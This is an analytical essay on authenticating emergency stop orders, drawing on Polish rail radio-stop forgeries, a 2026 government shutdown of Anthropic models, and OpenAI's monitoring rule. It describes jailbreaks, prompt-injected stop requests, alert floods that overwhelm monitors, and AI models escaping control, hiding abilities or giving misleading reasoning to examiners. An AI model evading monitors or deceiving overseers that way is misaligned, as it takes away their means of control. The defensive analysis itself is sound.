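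The channel also needs a withdrawal message that is ready before anyone makes a mistake. McGinnis said the FCC would recommend correcting a false alert over the same systems that carried it. For a halt order, this means preparing the text, deciding in advance who may send it, and making sure another person can do so if the original sender freezes. The withdrawal has to keep the false order from reaching more sites and notify the sites that have already stopped that it was false. Hawaii's agency completed these two steps 33 minutes apart.

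A forged withdrawal could cancel a genuine halt, so withdrawals need authentication at least as strong as the original order's. Each withdrawal should also carry the number of the order it cancels, so that nobody can replay it against a later order.

Staff will still want confirmation, as people in Hawaii did. If a hundred sites phone headquarters at once, most will not get through. The company could publish signed notices in several places that can handle the load, so that each site can check whether an order still stands without calling.

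## Trains stopped by forged radio signals

Hawaii's alert left people to decide what to do, but the emergency signal on Poland's railways, known as *radio-stop*, acts on trains directly. When a locomotive's radio picks it up, the emergency brake comes on automatically, so every train within range stops.

Poland decided to introduce radio-stop after a collision near Otłoczyn in August 1980. A freight train had set off without permission toward an oncoming passenger train on the same line. The traffic controllers knew the trains were about to collide but could not stop either one, and 67 people died. *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the Polish rail magazine Z Biegiem Szyn, traces the signal's history and misuse.

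A driver or signaller who sees danger can use radio-stop to halt trains at once, because the receiving radio does not check who sent the signal. For the same reason, an outsider with a suitable transmitter can halt them just as well.

### Five days in August 2023

Late on 25 August 2023, somebody began sending radio-stop signals around Szczecin, in north-western Poland. Between the signals, railway radios played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. PKP PLK, which manages the national rail network, said the signals had delayed more than 20 services, according to Notes from Poland (2023).

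On Sunday morning, trains stopped in Podlaskie, at the other end of the country, after somebody sent the signal three times. By about 1 p.m. police had detained two men, aged 24 and 29, at a flat in Białystok. One was a serving police officer, whom the force later dismissed. Both men faced up to eight years in prison on charges that included causing an imminent danger to land traffic.

The signals continued after the arrests. On Tuesday 29 August, Reuters (2023) reported that unauthorised signals had stopped 25 trains in the Łódź, Mazovia, Opole and Pomerania regions.

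The published counts differ mainly because they cover different periods and different kinds of disruption. Paganini (2023), in *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, wrote that the Friday night signals stopped at least 20 trains and paralysed traffic for hours, while the operator spoke of delays to more than 20 services. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) gave a figure of nearly 100 for the whole weekend, which included trains that were only delayed and probably the Szczecin trains. Adding the 25 trains on Tuesday gives an estimate of about 125 trains stopped or delayed over the five days, plus any affected on Monday or after 1 p.m. on Tuesday.

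That is a small disruption for a national railway. When electronic traffic control systems failed across much of Poland in March 2022, the railways withdrew 457 trains and delayed 1,328, Zubrzycka-Wasil reported for the country's Supreme Audit Office in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. The office also found that the infrastructure minister's crisis plan identified risks to road transport but not to rail.

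Officials disagreed about who was behind the signals. Zbigniew Hoffmann, secretary of a government committee on security and defence, had no doubt that Russia was. A deputy interior minister described an attempt to destabilise the country before the election on 15 October. In the first reports, including *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (Strzelecki, 2023), Stanisław Żaryn, deputy coordinator of the special services, mentioned Russian and Belarusian efforts to destabilise Poland. But he also said that Russia's interest in doing so was not enough to blame it for the incidents, and that the services had no information showing a direct link.

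The security website Niebezpiecznik thought pranks were more likely. It also objected to the word "hacking", because the sender doesn't need to break into anything and the instructions for making the signal are public.

The anthem is weak evidence because either a Russian agent or a Polish prankster could have played it. The arrests are more informative, but the charges covered only the three signals in Podlaskie. If the two men were still in custody on Tuesday, somebody else must have sent that day's signals, and copycats could have joined in at any point. Nothing in a radio-stop signal identifies its sender, so investigators have to find the transmitter or catch somebody using it, which can take a long time. In April 2025, Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW, 2025) announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man whom officers caught in the act after he had been stopping trains on bridges in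 Wrocław for more than a year.

### How often the alarm is genuine

Unauthorised signals were already common before August 2023. Poland's rail regulator counted 482 in 2022, more than one a day. In its report for 2018, it said some of the senders were thieves who stopped freight trains to steal fuel or gravel.

The State Commission on Railway Accident Investigation's *Annual Report 2024* also counts the signals that prevented an incident. Together with the earlier figures quoted in the Z Biegiem Szyn article, this gives the following record:

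| Period | Counted by | Unauthorised signals | Signals that prevented an accident or incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to mid-2017 | State auditors | 1,873 | 58 |
| 2018 | Rail regulator | 541 | no figure |
| 2019 | Rail regulator | 709 | no figure |
| 2020 | Rail regulator | 537 | no figure |
| 2021 | Rail regulator | 557 | no figure |
| 2022 | Rail regulator | 482 | no figure |
| 2023 | Accident commission | 676 | 70 |
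| 2024 | Accident commission | 806 | 63 |

The jump between 2022 and 2023 may be partly due to the change of source. For 2021, the regulator recorded 557 unauthorised signals, while the commission recorded 460 from unidentified senders. The commission's figures still rose, to 676 in 2023 and 806 in 2024. These figures do not show why the number rose. Niebezpiecznik had predicted more incidents because anybody could send the signal, and the publicity may have encouraged some people to try.

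Railway staff also raise false alarms. The commission classed 164 signals from drivers and signallers as unjustified in 2024, up from 110 the year before. Only 63 of the 1,033 alarms in 2024, about 6 per cent, were genuine.

Radio-stop is still useful despite the misuse. Most false alarms cause some delay, while a single collision like the one at Otłoczyn can kill dozens of people. The auditors credited the signal with preventing about ten accidents a year. They criticized the operator for doing little about the misuse except recording it and looking for the senders, with poor results.

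People would normally learn to ignore an alarm that is false 94 per cent of the time. This one stops trains anyway because the brake applies automatically, whether or not the driver believes the signal. Drivers and signallers must still decide when it is safe to move again, and a long run of false alarms could make them decide too quickly.

Better authentication would remove only some of the false alarms. If it had blocked every outside signal in 2024 and nothing else had changed, 164 of the remaining 227 alarms, or 72 per cent, would still have been unjustified. Some of these may have come from drivers who braked for something that turned out to be harmless. A railway should accept such mistakes, because a driver who waits to be certain may stop too late.

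### The move to digital radio

Poland plans to fix the problem with GSM-R, a form of mobile phone technology made for railways that encrypts communications and gives access only to registered radios. In a presentation on the change, Pawlik (2018) listed both radio-stop and the digital system's emergency call as ways to brake trains across an area. He also called for a separate assessment of how the new radio would affect safety for both the track operator and the train companies. Even a secure radio system can make a railway more dangerous if staff can no longer reach a train in time.

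In 2023 the plan was to upgrade the network by 2025. In August 2024 the operator, PKP PLK, was still in mediation with its contractor, a consortium that included Nokia (PKP PLK, 2024). In its account, which gives only one side of the dispute, the operator blamed the pandemic and the war in Ukraine for part of the delay and accused the consortium of poor work and insufficient effort.

The first sections of the new radio network, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, went into full service in December 2025. According to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), further sections due by 8 March 2026 would bring the total to about 1,500 km. Railway PRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* put the whole project at about 14,000 km and more than 3 billion zlotys (€710 million). The new radio would therefore cover only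 about a tenth of the planned network more than two and a half years after the August incidents. In May 2026 the contractor was putting up the last mast on the 224 km line from Warsaw to the south, with tests due to start that August.

PKP PLK expects the system to greatly reduce unauthorised alarms. Where trains still depend on the old radio, a forger can still stop them.

The new system may also exclude someone with a good reason to stop a train. Suppose a contractor clearing trees sees a lorry stuck on the track. Under the old system, the contractor could stop trains with any working railway radio within reach, but the new one requires a radio that is registered with the network and has coverage.

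Judging by the commission's figures, this would rarely matter. All 63 genuine alarms in 2024 came from within the railway. The controllers at Otłoczyn were also staff at known posts, so a railway could have issued them registered radios. But the commission classed every signal from outside the railway as unjustified. If it did so only because of where the signals came from, it would have counted an outsider's honest warning as misuse.

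Poland already has another way for outsiders to raise an alarm. Level crossings carry yellow stickers with identification numbers. Anyone who sees a danger can call emergency services on 112 and read out the sticker's number, so the operator can identify the exact crossing. In 2024 the system recorded 8,560 potential hazards. Staff halted traffic in 402 cases and ordered trains to slow down in another 764.

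The 402 halts are more than six times the number of genuine radio-stop signals, although the commission does not say how many proved necessary. The phone route is slower because the caller has to explain the problem to somebody who then alerts the railway, and a fast train may reach the crossing first. But it lets anybody report a danger without giving them control of the brakes. An AI company could likewise let any employee or customer report a danger while allowing only registered duty staff to send a halt order. This works only if somebody is always on duty to answer reports.

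Digital radio makes railways newly dependent on shared equipment. In May 2026 a fault in GSM-R, the railway's digital radio system, disrupted trains across southern England. Sear explained in *Weekly Wrap* that railways have to limit or stop services when they cannot be sure that drivers will receive emergency calls. A network that keeps forgers out can therefore cause a much larger stoppage when it fails than a forged signal would. An AI company that sends every halt order through one central service would also have to choose, during an outage, between limiting or stopping its systems and running them without a reliable emergency stop.

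### The brake link on American freight trains

American freight trains have a similar weakness in a different part of their brakes. An air pipe runs the full length of the train. The driver lowers the pressure at the front, and each wagon brakes as the change reaches it. If something blocks the pipe, the wagons behind the blockage may not brake. To guard against a failure to stop, a radio unit in the locomotive can signal a unit on the last wagon to let air out from the back.

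In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that an attacker could forge these commands. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) explains that the messages rely on a checksum, a short value calculated from each message. A checksum reveals accidental errors, but it contains no secret, so a forger can calculate a correct one.

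CISA warned that a forged command could stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail. The risk of brake failure makes this weakness potentially worse than the Polish one, because the same open link that could produce a false halt could also leave a driver unable to stop.

The public warning came thirteen years after the first report. According to Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, the researcher Neil Smith told the government's industrial security team about the problem in 2012 and raised it again with CISA in 2024. The Association of American Railroads, whose standards committee maintains the protocol, declined to patch the old system and plans to introduce a replacement by 2027.

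The association's decision suggests that it sees the weakness as a reason to replace ageing equipment on schedule, not as an emergency. That view has some support, since CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the weakness, and an attacker has to be within radio range of the train and cannot attack over the internet. But CISA rated the weakness 8.1 out of 10 for severity on one version of the standard scale and 7.2 on a newer version.

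The absence of reported attacks is also hard to interpret. A Polish signaller who hears a radio-stop alarm knows that somebody sent it, while an American crew whose train brakes without warning may suspect a leaking pipe or a faulty valve and never consider a forged message.

Operators have few ways to protect themselves in the meantime. CISA recommended firewalls and keeping control equipment off the internet, but neither prevents a forged message from reaching a train by radio. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, said it could offer no countermeasures for its own products because the weakness is in the shared protocol, and that it planned no software fix.

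Replacing a shared protocol is difficult because the units at both ends of a train must use the same one. A new rear unit that rejects unauthenticated commands would also reject a genuine emergency command from an old locomotive. If it accepts both authenticated and unauthenticated commands, a forger can keep sending unauthenticated ones. Any company that adds authentication to an existing halt channel will face this problem, so it needs a firm date for switching off the old method as well as one for introducing the new.

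### When stopping is the safe state

A machine's *safe state* is the condition it should enter when something goes wrong. For a train, this is usually standing still, because a stationary train cannot run into anything and the signals behind it should hold other trains back. A railway can therefore tolerate hundreds of false alarms a year.

The operator similarly said in August 2023 that the forged signals had put no passengers in danger. Radio-stop is separate from the equipment that controls rail traffic, so a forger could stop a train but not send it onto the wrong track. This limit made the forgeries much less harmful. The Discord agent had no such limit, so the impersonator could do more than shut it down.

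But stopping a train can be dangerous. ABW, the security agency, said that the man who stopped trains on Wrocław's bridges had created a risk of a large-scale disaster. The agency had some reason to stress how serious the case was, just as the operator had reason to reassure passengers, but the concern is plausible. Passengers cannot easily leave a train on a bridge, and rescuers may struggle to reach it. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, it may be safer to drive out of it before stopping. Sudden braking can also throw standing passengers to the floor or, on a long freight train, push the wagons together hard enough to derail some of them.

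The signal brakes every train in range, even one on a bridge, where a driver might choose not to stop. Letting drivers override the brake would help in that case, but it would also let a driver who wrongly dismissed the alarm carry on towards a collision.

Most AI services can stop safely at any moment, but some tasks, like a train crossing a bridge, are unsafe to stop partway. An agent might have moved half of a hospital's records to a new database, or be adjusting the cooling in a factory. The AI system should not decide whether it is safe to stop, because a faulty or misbehaving system could keep postponing the halt. Its operators can identify such tasks in advance and arrange for a person or a simpler program to take over when a halt order arrives. They can also set a short time limit, after which the system stops even if the handover is incomplete.

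## Government orders to shut down AI models

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both off for all customers worldwide. The letter was genuine, and Bloomberg published its text four days later, so anyone forging such an order now has a real one to copy.

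Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same system. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

The order followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials suggested taking it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) added that at least five other companies contacted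 officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, and was told only that the reason was a "national security threat".

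The table combines these reports with the time in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and copies of three service notices. Two of the copies are from the outage-tracking site IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). IsDown's times are assumed to be in UTC. The third copy is Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

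| Eastern Time | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials demand withdrawal within 90 minutes, according to the Anthropic source | 4 h 21 min before |
| 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
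| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | About 4 h 40 min |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion, a company that makes workplace software, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |

Anthropic spent part of that evening arguing with officials, so the table is weak evidence of how fast the company's engineers could have switched the models off.

Little is public about how anyone checked that the letter was genuine. Anthropic's statement gives the minute it arrived but not how it was delivered. The closest thing to verification is two phone calls described in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), which relies on a US official. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a letter was coming. After reading it, Amodei called back and said it effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied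 that this was the goal.

That second call worked partly as a call-back, although Amodei seems to have been asking what the order meant, not whether it was real. Axios did not report whether he used a phone number from an independent source. The long exchanges with officials that day would have been hard for an impostor to stage. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the report appeared the day after the shutdown.

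The halt then had to be passed on to other companies. Amazon's cloud service sold access to the models under its own name, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke that access. Notion had built Fable 5 into its own product and disabled it separately. Each step needed its own halt order, and a forger could fake any of these orders by posing as Anthropic instead of the government. Amazon's notice directed customers to the statement on Anthropic's website, where they could easily check that the halt was real.

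The shutdown was also much broader than the order. Lutnick had restricted access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. A forger could exploit the same weakness by demanding a narrow restriction that the company can enforce only by cutting off all users.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

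In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Officials therefore presented the order as a last resort. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call.

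Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that withdrawing a model over such a finding would stop every company from releasing new ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

The company's later tests strengthen its case. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. These are the company's own results, and the government has not published the tests it says it ran. But if other public models could do the same work, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from foreign intelligence services.

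The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it needs a licence to export something. Lawyers disagreed about whether answering a foreign user's questions over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible on its face but thought its application to remote use was far from clear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called extending it to remote use a "considerable stretch". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that three published Commerce opinions had treated remote access to software as outside the rules.

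Anthropic obeyed the order first and objected afterwards. That was probably prudent, since Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". But it shows that a company may carry out an order even when it doubts the order is legal, and an impostor can exploit the same caution.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Restarting took far longer than stopping. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and government specialists asked for further changes, which agency heads then approved one after another. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. His letter granting permission went to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

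The company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, so some customers got back a less useful model.

The loss was limited for many customers because Anthropic's other models kept running. Notion moved customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Others had to find out which of their systems depended on the withdrawn models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for indirect connections too, such as sales software that automatically selects the latest model.

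At least one customer described much greater harm. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" damage to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

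### Fake emergency requests from the police

Criminals already pose as the authorities to get data from technology companies, rather than to stop a service. US law lets a company hand over customer information without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Police make *emergency data requests* under this rule, for example to trace a kidnapped child.

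Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to people who sent forged requests in 2021. Discord acknowledged that it had also complied with one. Its staff had confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account, and only later learned that an intruder had taken over the account.

The method works because someone may die if a company delays a genuine request. The reviewer has no judge's order to look up and must rely mainly on the message and its sender. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and foreign forces send requests too. No reviewer can know them all, and a criminal needs to break into only one poorly protected mailbox among them.

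In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were sending fraudulent requests from compromised American and foreign government email accounts. It said the criminals used the urgency of the requests to cut short the companies' checks. It advised reviewers to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the agency would normally cite the legal provisions in the request.

A call-back to the agency is a stronger check. Many large companies also use online portals where officers must register before submitting requests, and a firm called Kodex checks officers' identities for several companies. With a portal, a hijacked mailbox is no longer enough by itself to submit a forged request. But a thief who steals an officer's portal login can still get in, so unusual requests still need a call-back.

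### How a shutdown letter could be forged

The genuine letter of 12 June had many of the features staff learn to distrust. It arrived after 5 p.m. on a Friday, following a demand with a 90-minute deadline. It threatened penalties and gave no specific details of the security concern. It was also the first time the Commerce Department had used that power, so Anthropic had no earlier order to compare it with.

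Even the FBI's advice about legal provisions could have misled a careful reviewer. Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce had restricted foreigners of every nationality while citing a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. A reviewer checking for suspicious citations might have taken the real order for a fake, and a cautious company could then have failed to carry out the halt.

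These letters are private, so a company cannot check one against a public register. Kessler also told Congress that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as some export licences do. An impostor therefore has to imitate only one department, and officials elsewhere in government may not know whether an order exists.

Other differences make a forged shutdown order easier to guard against than a forged data request. Only a few officials could plausibly order a company to withdraw a model, so the company can agree in advance on their names, telephone numbers and public signing keys. A forged order is also much harder to hide. Customers notice when a model disappears, and journalists call the department named in the order, which can deny issuing it. Someone who steals personal data with a forged request may go undetected for months, and the company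 cannot get the data back.

However, a forger may need an outage of only a few hours. That could disable a security team's tools during an attack on its network, or disrupt a competitor's product launch. Anthropic took almost three weeks to get its models back after a genuine order because it had to satisfy several agencies. After a forgery, it would only have to establish that the order was fake, but it should prepare by keeping the models ready to restart.

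There is usually time for a call-back. A ten-minute call-back would have taken about 4 per cent of the time between the letter's arrival and the loss of access on 12 June, or 11 per cent of the earlier 90-minute deadline. Engineers could have prepared the shutdown in those minutes without carrying it out. But the department needs somebody on duty who knows about the order and can answer on a Friday night.

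### The AI Kill Switch Act

Days before the letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein argued that Congress would have to set standards and a defined process. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create such a process. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported.

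The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The homeland security secretary would act through the director of CISA, the agency that warned about forged brake commands on American trains.

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The secretary could order any of these in an emergency. A forged order to suspend a single account may be a more serious risk than one to shut down a whole model, which would attract attention within minutes. If one customer loses access, the company may treat it as routine, so an impostor could use such an order to cut off a competitor or a newspaper for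 days.

*Graduated measures.* The secretary would have to consider requiring milder steps, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to an earlier version. These steps could greatly reduce the harm from a forged order, since a company might slow a model down as soon as an order arrived and shut it down only after confirming the order through the call-back. But the bill bases the choice of measure on how severe and immediate the danger is, not on how certain the company is that the order is real. The secretary would also be required only to consider milder steps, not to adopt them.

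Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a system escaping its operator's control, hiding its abilities from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. A jailbreak that researchers find in testing does not clearly qualify, so the bill might not have authorised the June order. The bill would also leave the export-control letters in place, so companies would have to be ready for genuine orders from two departments.

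The consultation could help a company that doubts an order, because two other offices should know about any genuine one. But the bill does not require either office to sign the order or to answer a company's call. If it did, an impostor would have to fake confirmation from several officials.

Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction is a covered incident, so a company that learned an attacker had blocked a genuine order would have 15 days to report it. The definition does not mention forged orders. A company that obeyed one would not have to report it unless it led to some other covered incident, and if the company stayed silent, other companies would have no warning that someone was sending forged orders.

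A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. The government would then check compliance through an audit or inspection. If the order was forged, a confirmation sent to the real department would expose the forgery, but only after the model was off. If staff sent the confirmation to an address in the forged order, only the forger would see it. An acknowledgement sent before the shutdown, to a contact the company already has on file, would take little effort and catch many forgeries.

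*Appeals.* The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. The secretary has five days to decide, and if there is no response by then, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Keeping the order in force makes sense, because a company could otherwise delay a genuine halt for up to a week by filing a petition. But these steps are for disputes about whether an order was justified. A company that suspects a forgery needs an answer within minutes, and the bill does not require the department to provide one.

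A company that disobeys an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That maximum is about 15 times what a company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns from the system each day. The bill has no penalty for stopping a model because of a forged order, so a worried legal department will probably advise obeying an order before verifying it.

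The threat of a $20 million fine is weaker than it looks. The department could impose a fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and would have to consider the company's good-faith efforts to comply. Companies must act "as soon as practicable", which arguably leaves time for a short call-back. Small violations and technical defects do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days. But a person on duty at midnight is more likely to remember the $20 million than these provisions. One sentence protecting a company that spends a limited time checking an order would remove much of the pressure to comply without checking.

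The bill as introduced does not specify who may deliver a shutdown order, what proof must accompany it or how a company can confirm it. CISA could partly fill this gap without a change to the bill, because it would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of the law taking effect. Those standards could cover signatures, duty telephone numbers and drills. But the bill sets no waiting period for emergency orders, so for up to six months companies could receive real orders with no agreed way to recognise them.

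The bill had not become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, who had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. If it doesn't pass by early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

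### Stop powers in other countries

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before issuing an order, it can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the two sides have been talking for weeks, a forger would find it harder to pass off a sudden order as real. In an emergency with no prior dialogue, a European provider would face the same problem as an American one.

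China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow the authorities to order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Regulators can also stop an AI service under laws that were not written for AI. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Users elsewhere kept their access because OpenAI could block a single country. It could do this far more easily than Anthropic could sort its users by nationality.

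Every additional authority that can order a shutdown makes forgery easier. A company with customers in fifty countries may receive a genuine order in a language its duty staff cannot read, from an office they have never dealt with. Police requests pose the same difficulty. The company can limit the damage from a forged order by applying each country's order only in that country, and by calling the issuing office back to confirm the order before doing anything that affects users elsewhere.

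### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

A company also has to decide when to stop its own systems. OpenAI described a rule for this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The company had paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

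The rule depends on automated monitoring of models in training and testing. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity.

If the system identifies a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble if each stage takes the full time allowed.

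The rule's main merit is that doubt leads to a pause. At OpenAI, staff who want to continue a run have to prove by a deadline that nothing is wrong, whereas in many organisations staff who want to stop an expensive project have to prove that something is wrong, and the project continues while they argue. An attacker cannot keep the run going by preventing staff from reaching each other, because the rule calls for a pause if they reach no conclusion. Somebody still has to carry out the pause, though, and OpenAI did not say that the run stops automatically if nobody answers the page.

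False halts also do relatively little harm here. The rule covers training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools such as web browsers, and all use of Astra with tools. Pausing a training run wastes computing time and delays research, but it doesn't cut off the public. OpenAI already accepts that the monitoring itself takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of that used by the monitored activity.

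The rule creates a new way to cause a false halt without forging an order. An attacker who can make harmless activity look like a security breach can trigger an alert. If the staff are still uncertain after half an hour, they will carry out the halt themselves, even if they aren't convinced the breach is real.

Sending many alerts at once makes this easier. Suppose two teams are on duty and each needs ten minutes to clear a false alert. Together they can clear six within the deadline, so if seven false alerts arrive at once, they have to pause an activity. They can handle a steady 12 alerts an hour, but at 24 an hour they fall behind by 12 every hour, and after 30 minutes each new alert waits about half an hour before anyone looks at it. From then on, almost every alert would lead to a pause. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for false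 alerts or the number of staff on duty.

A flood can also cause a missed halt if tired staff start dismissing alerts too readily, as operators at the DuPont plant did. Staff may also rely on the model's written reasoning because it is quick to read. Fortune (2026) noted that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals, so a misbehaving model could give hurried examiners an innocent explanation.

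OpenAI could reduce both risks by grouping alerts with the same cause and pausing only the activity that produces them, instead of everything the teams have not yet reviewed. When alerts suddenly surge, it should also bring in more staff and investigate where they come from. It should not extend the deadline whenever the teams are busy, because an attacker who wanted a dangerous run to continue could then postpone the deadline by sending more alerts.

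A company that receives a shutdown order from a government could use the same deadline. Staff would immediately call the department back, prepare the shutdown while they waited, and carry it out after 30 minutes unless they had established that the order was forged. This would limit the delay to a genuine halt, but an impostor could tie up the department's telephone lines for half an hour and get the shutdown anyway. A false halt would do far more harm to a public service than to a training run, so the company would need a second way of reaching the department, and a milder first step, such as slowing the model down, for orders it still could not confirm.

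## Stop requests sent to AI agents as text

An AI agent that receives an order to stop often has only the words of the order to go on, whereas Anthropic could phone the Commerce Department when its letter arrived. The language model inside the agent works on one long text, to which the surrounding software keeps adding the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the files the agent opens and the results its tools return. If somebody plants a line in a spreadsheet saying that a human overseer wants an emergency halt, the model reads the same words that a real overseer might have typed.

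The software labels each part of this text as coming from the company that built the agent, the user or a tool, and developers train their models to give these parts different weight. But the labels can mislead. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent some of their stop requests in messages labelled as the user's, but put them where the agent normally reads output from the computer. Such a request could have come from the user or from any program that prints text.

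*Prompt injection* means planting instructions where a model will read them. Attackers mostly use it to make an agent do something extra, such as reveal a password. A forged halt order can look harmless because an agent that obeys it does less than before.

An operator can avoid the problem by ending the program that runs the agent, as Yue did after three typed orders failed. But typing "stop" is quicker if it works, and a person whose agent runs on another company's computers may have no other way to stop it.

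### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool output as information rather than orders. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but act on what the user wants. It should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

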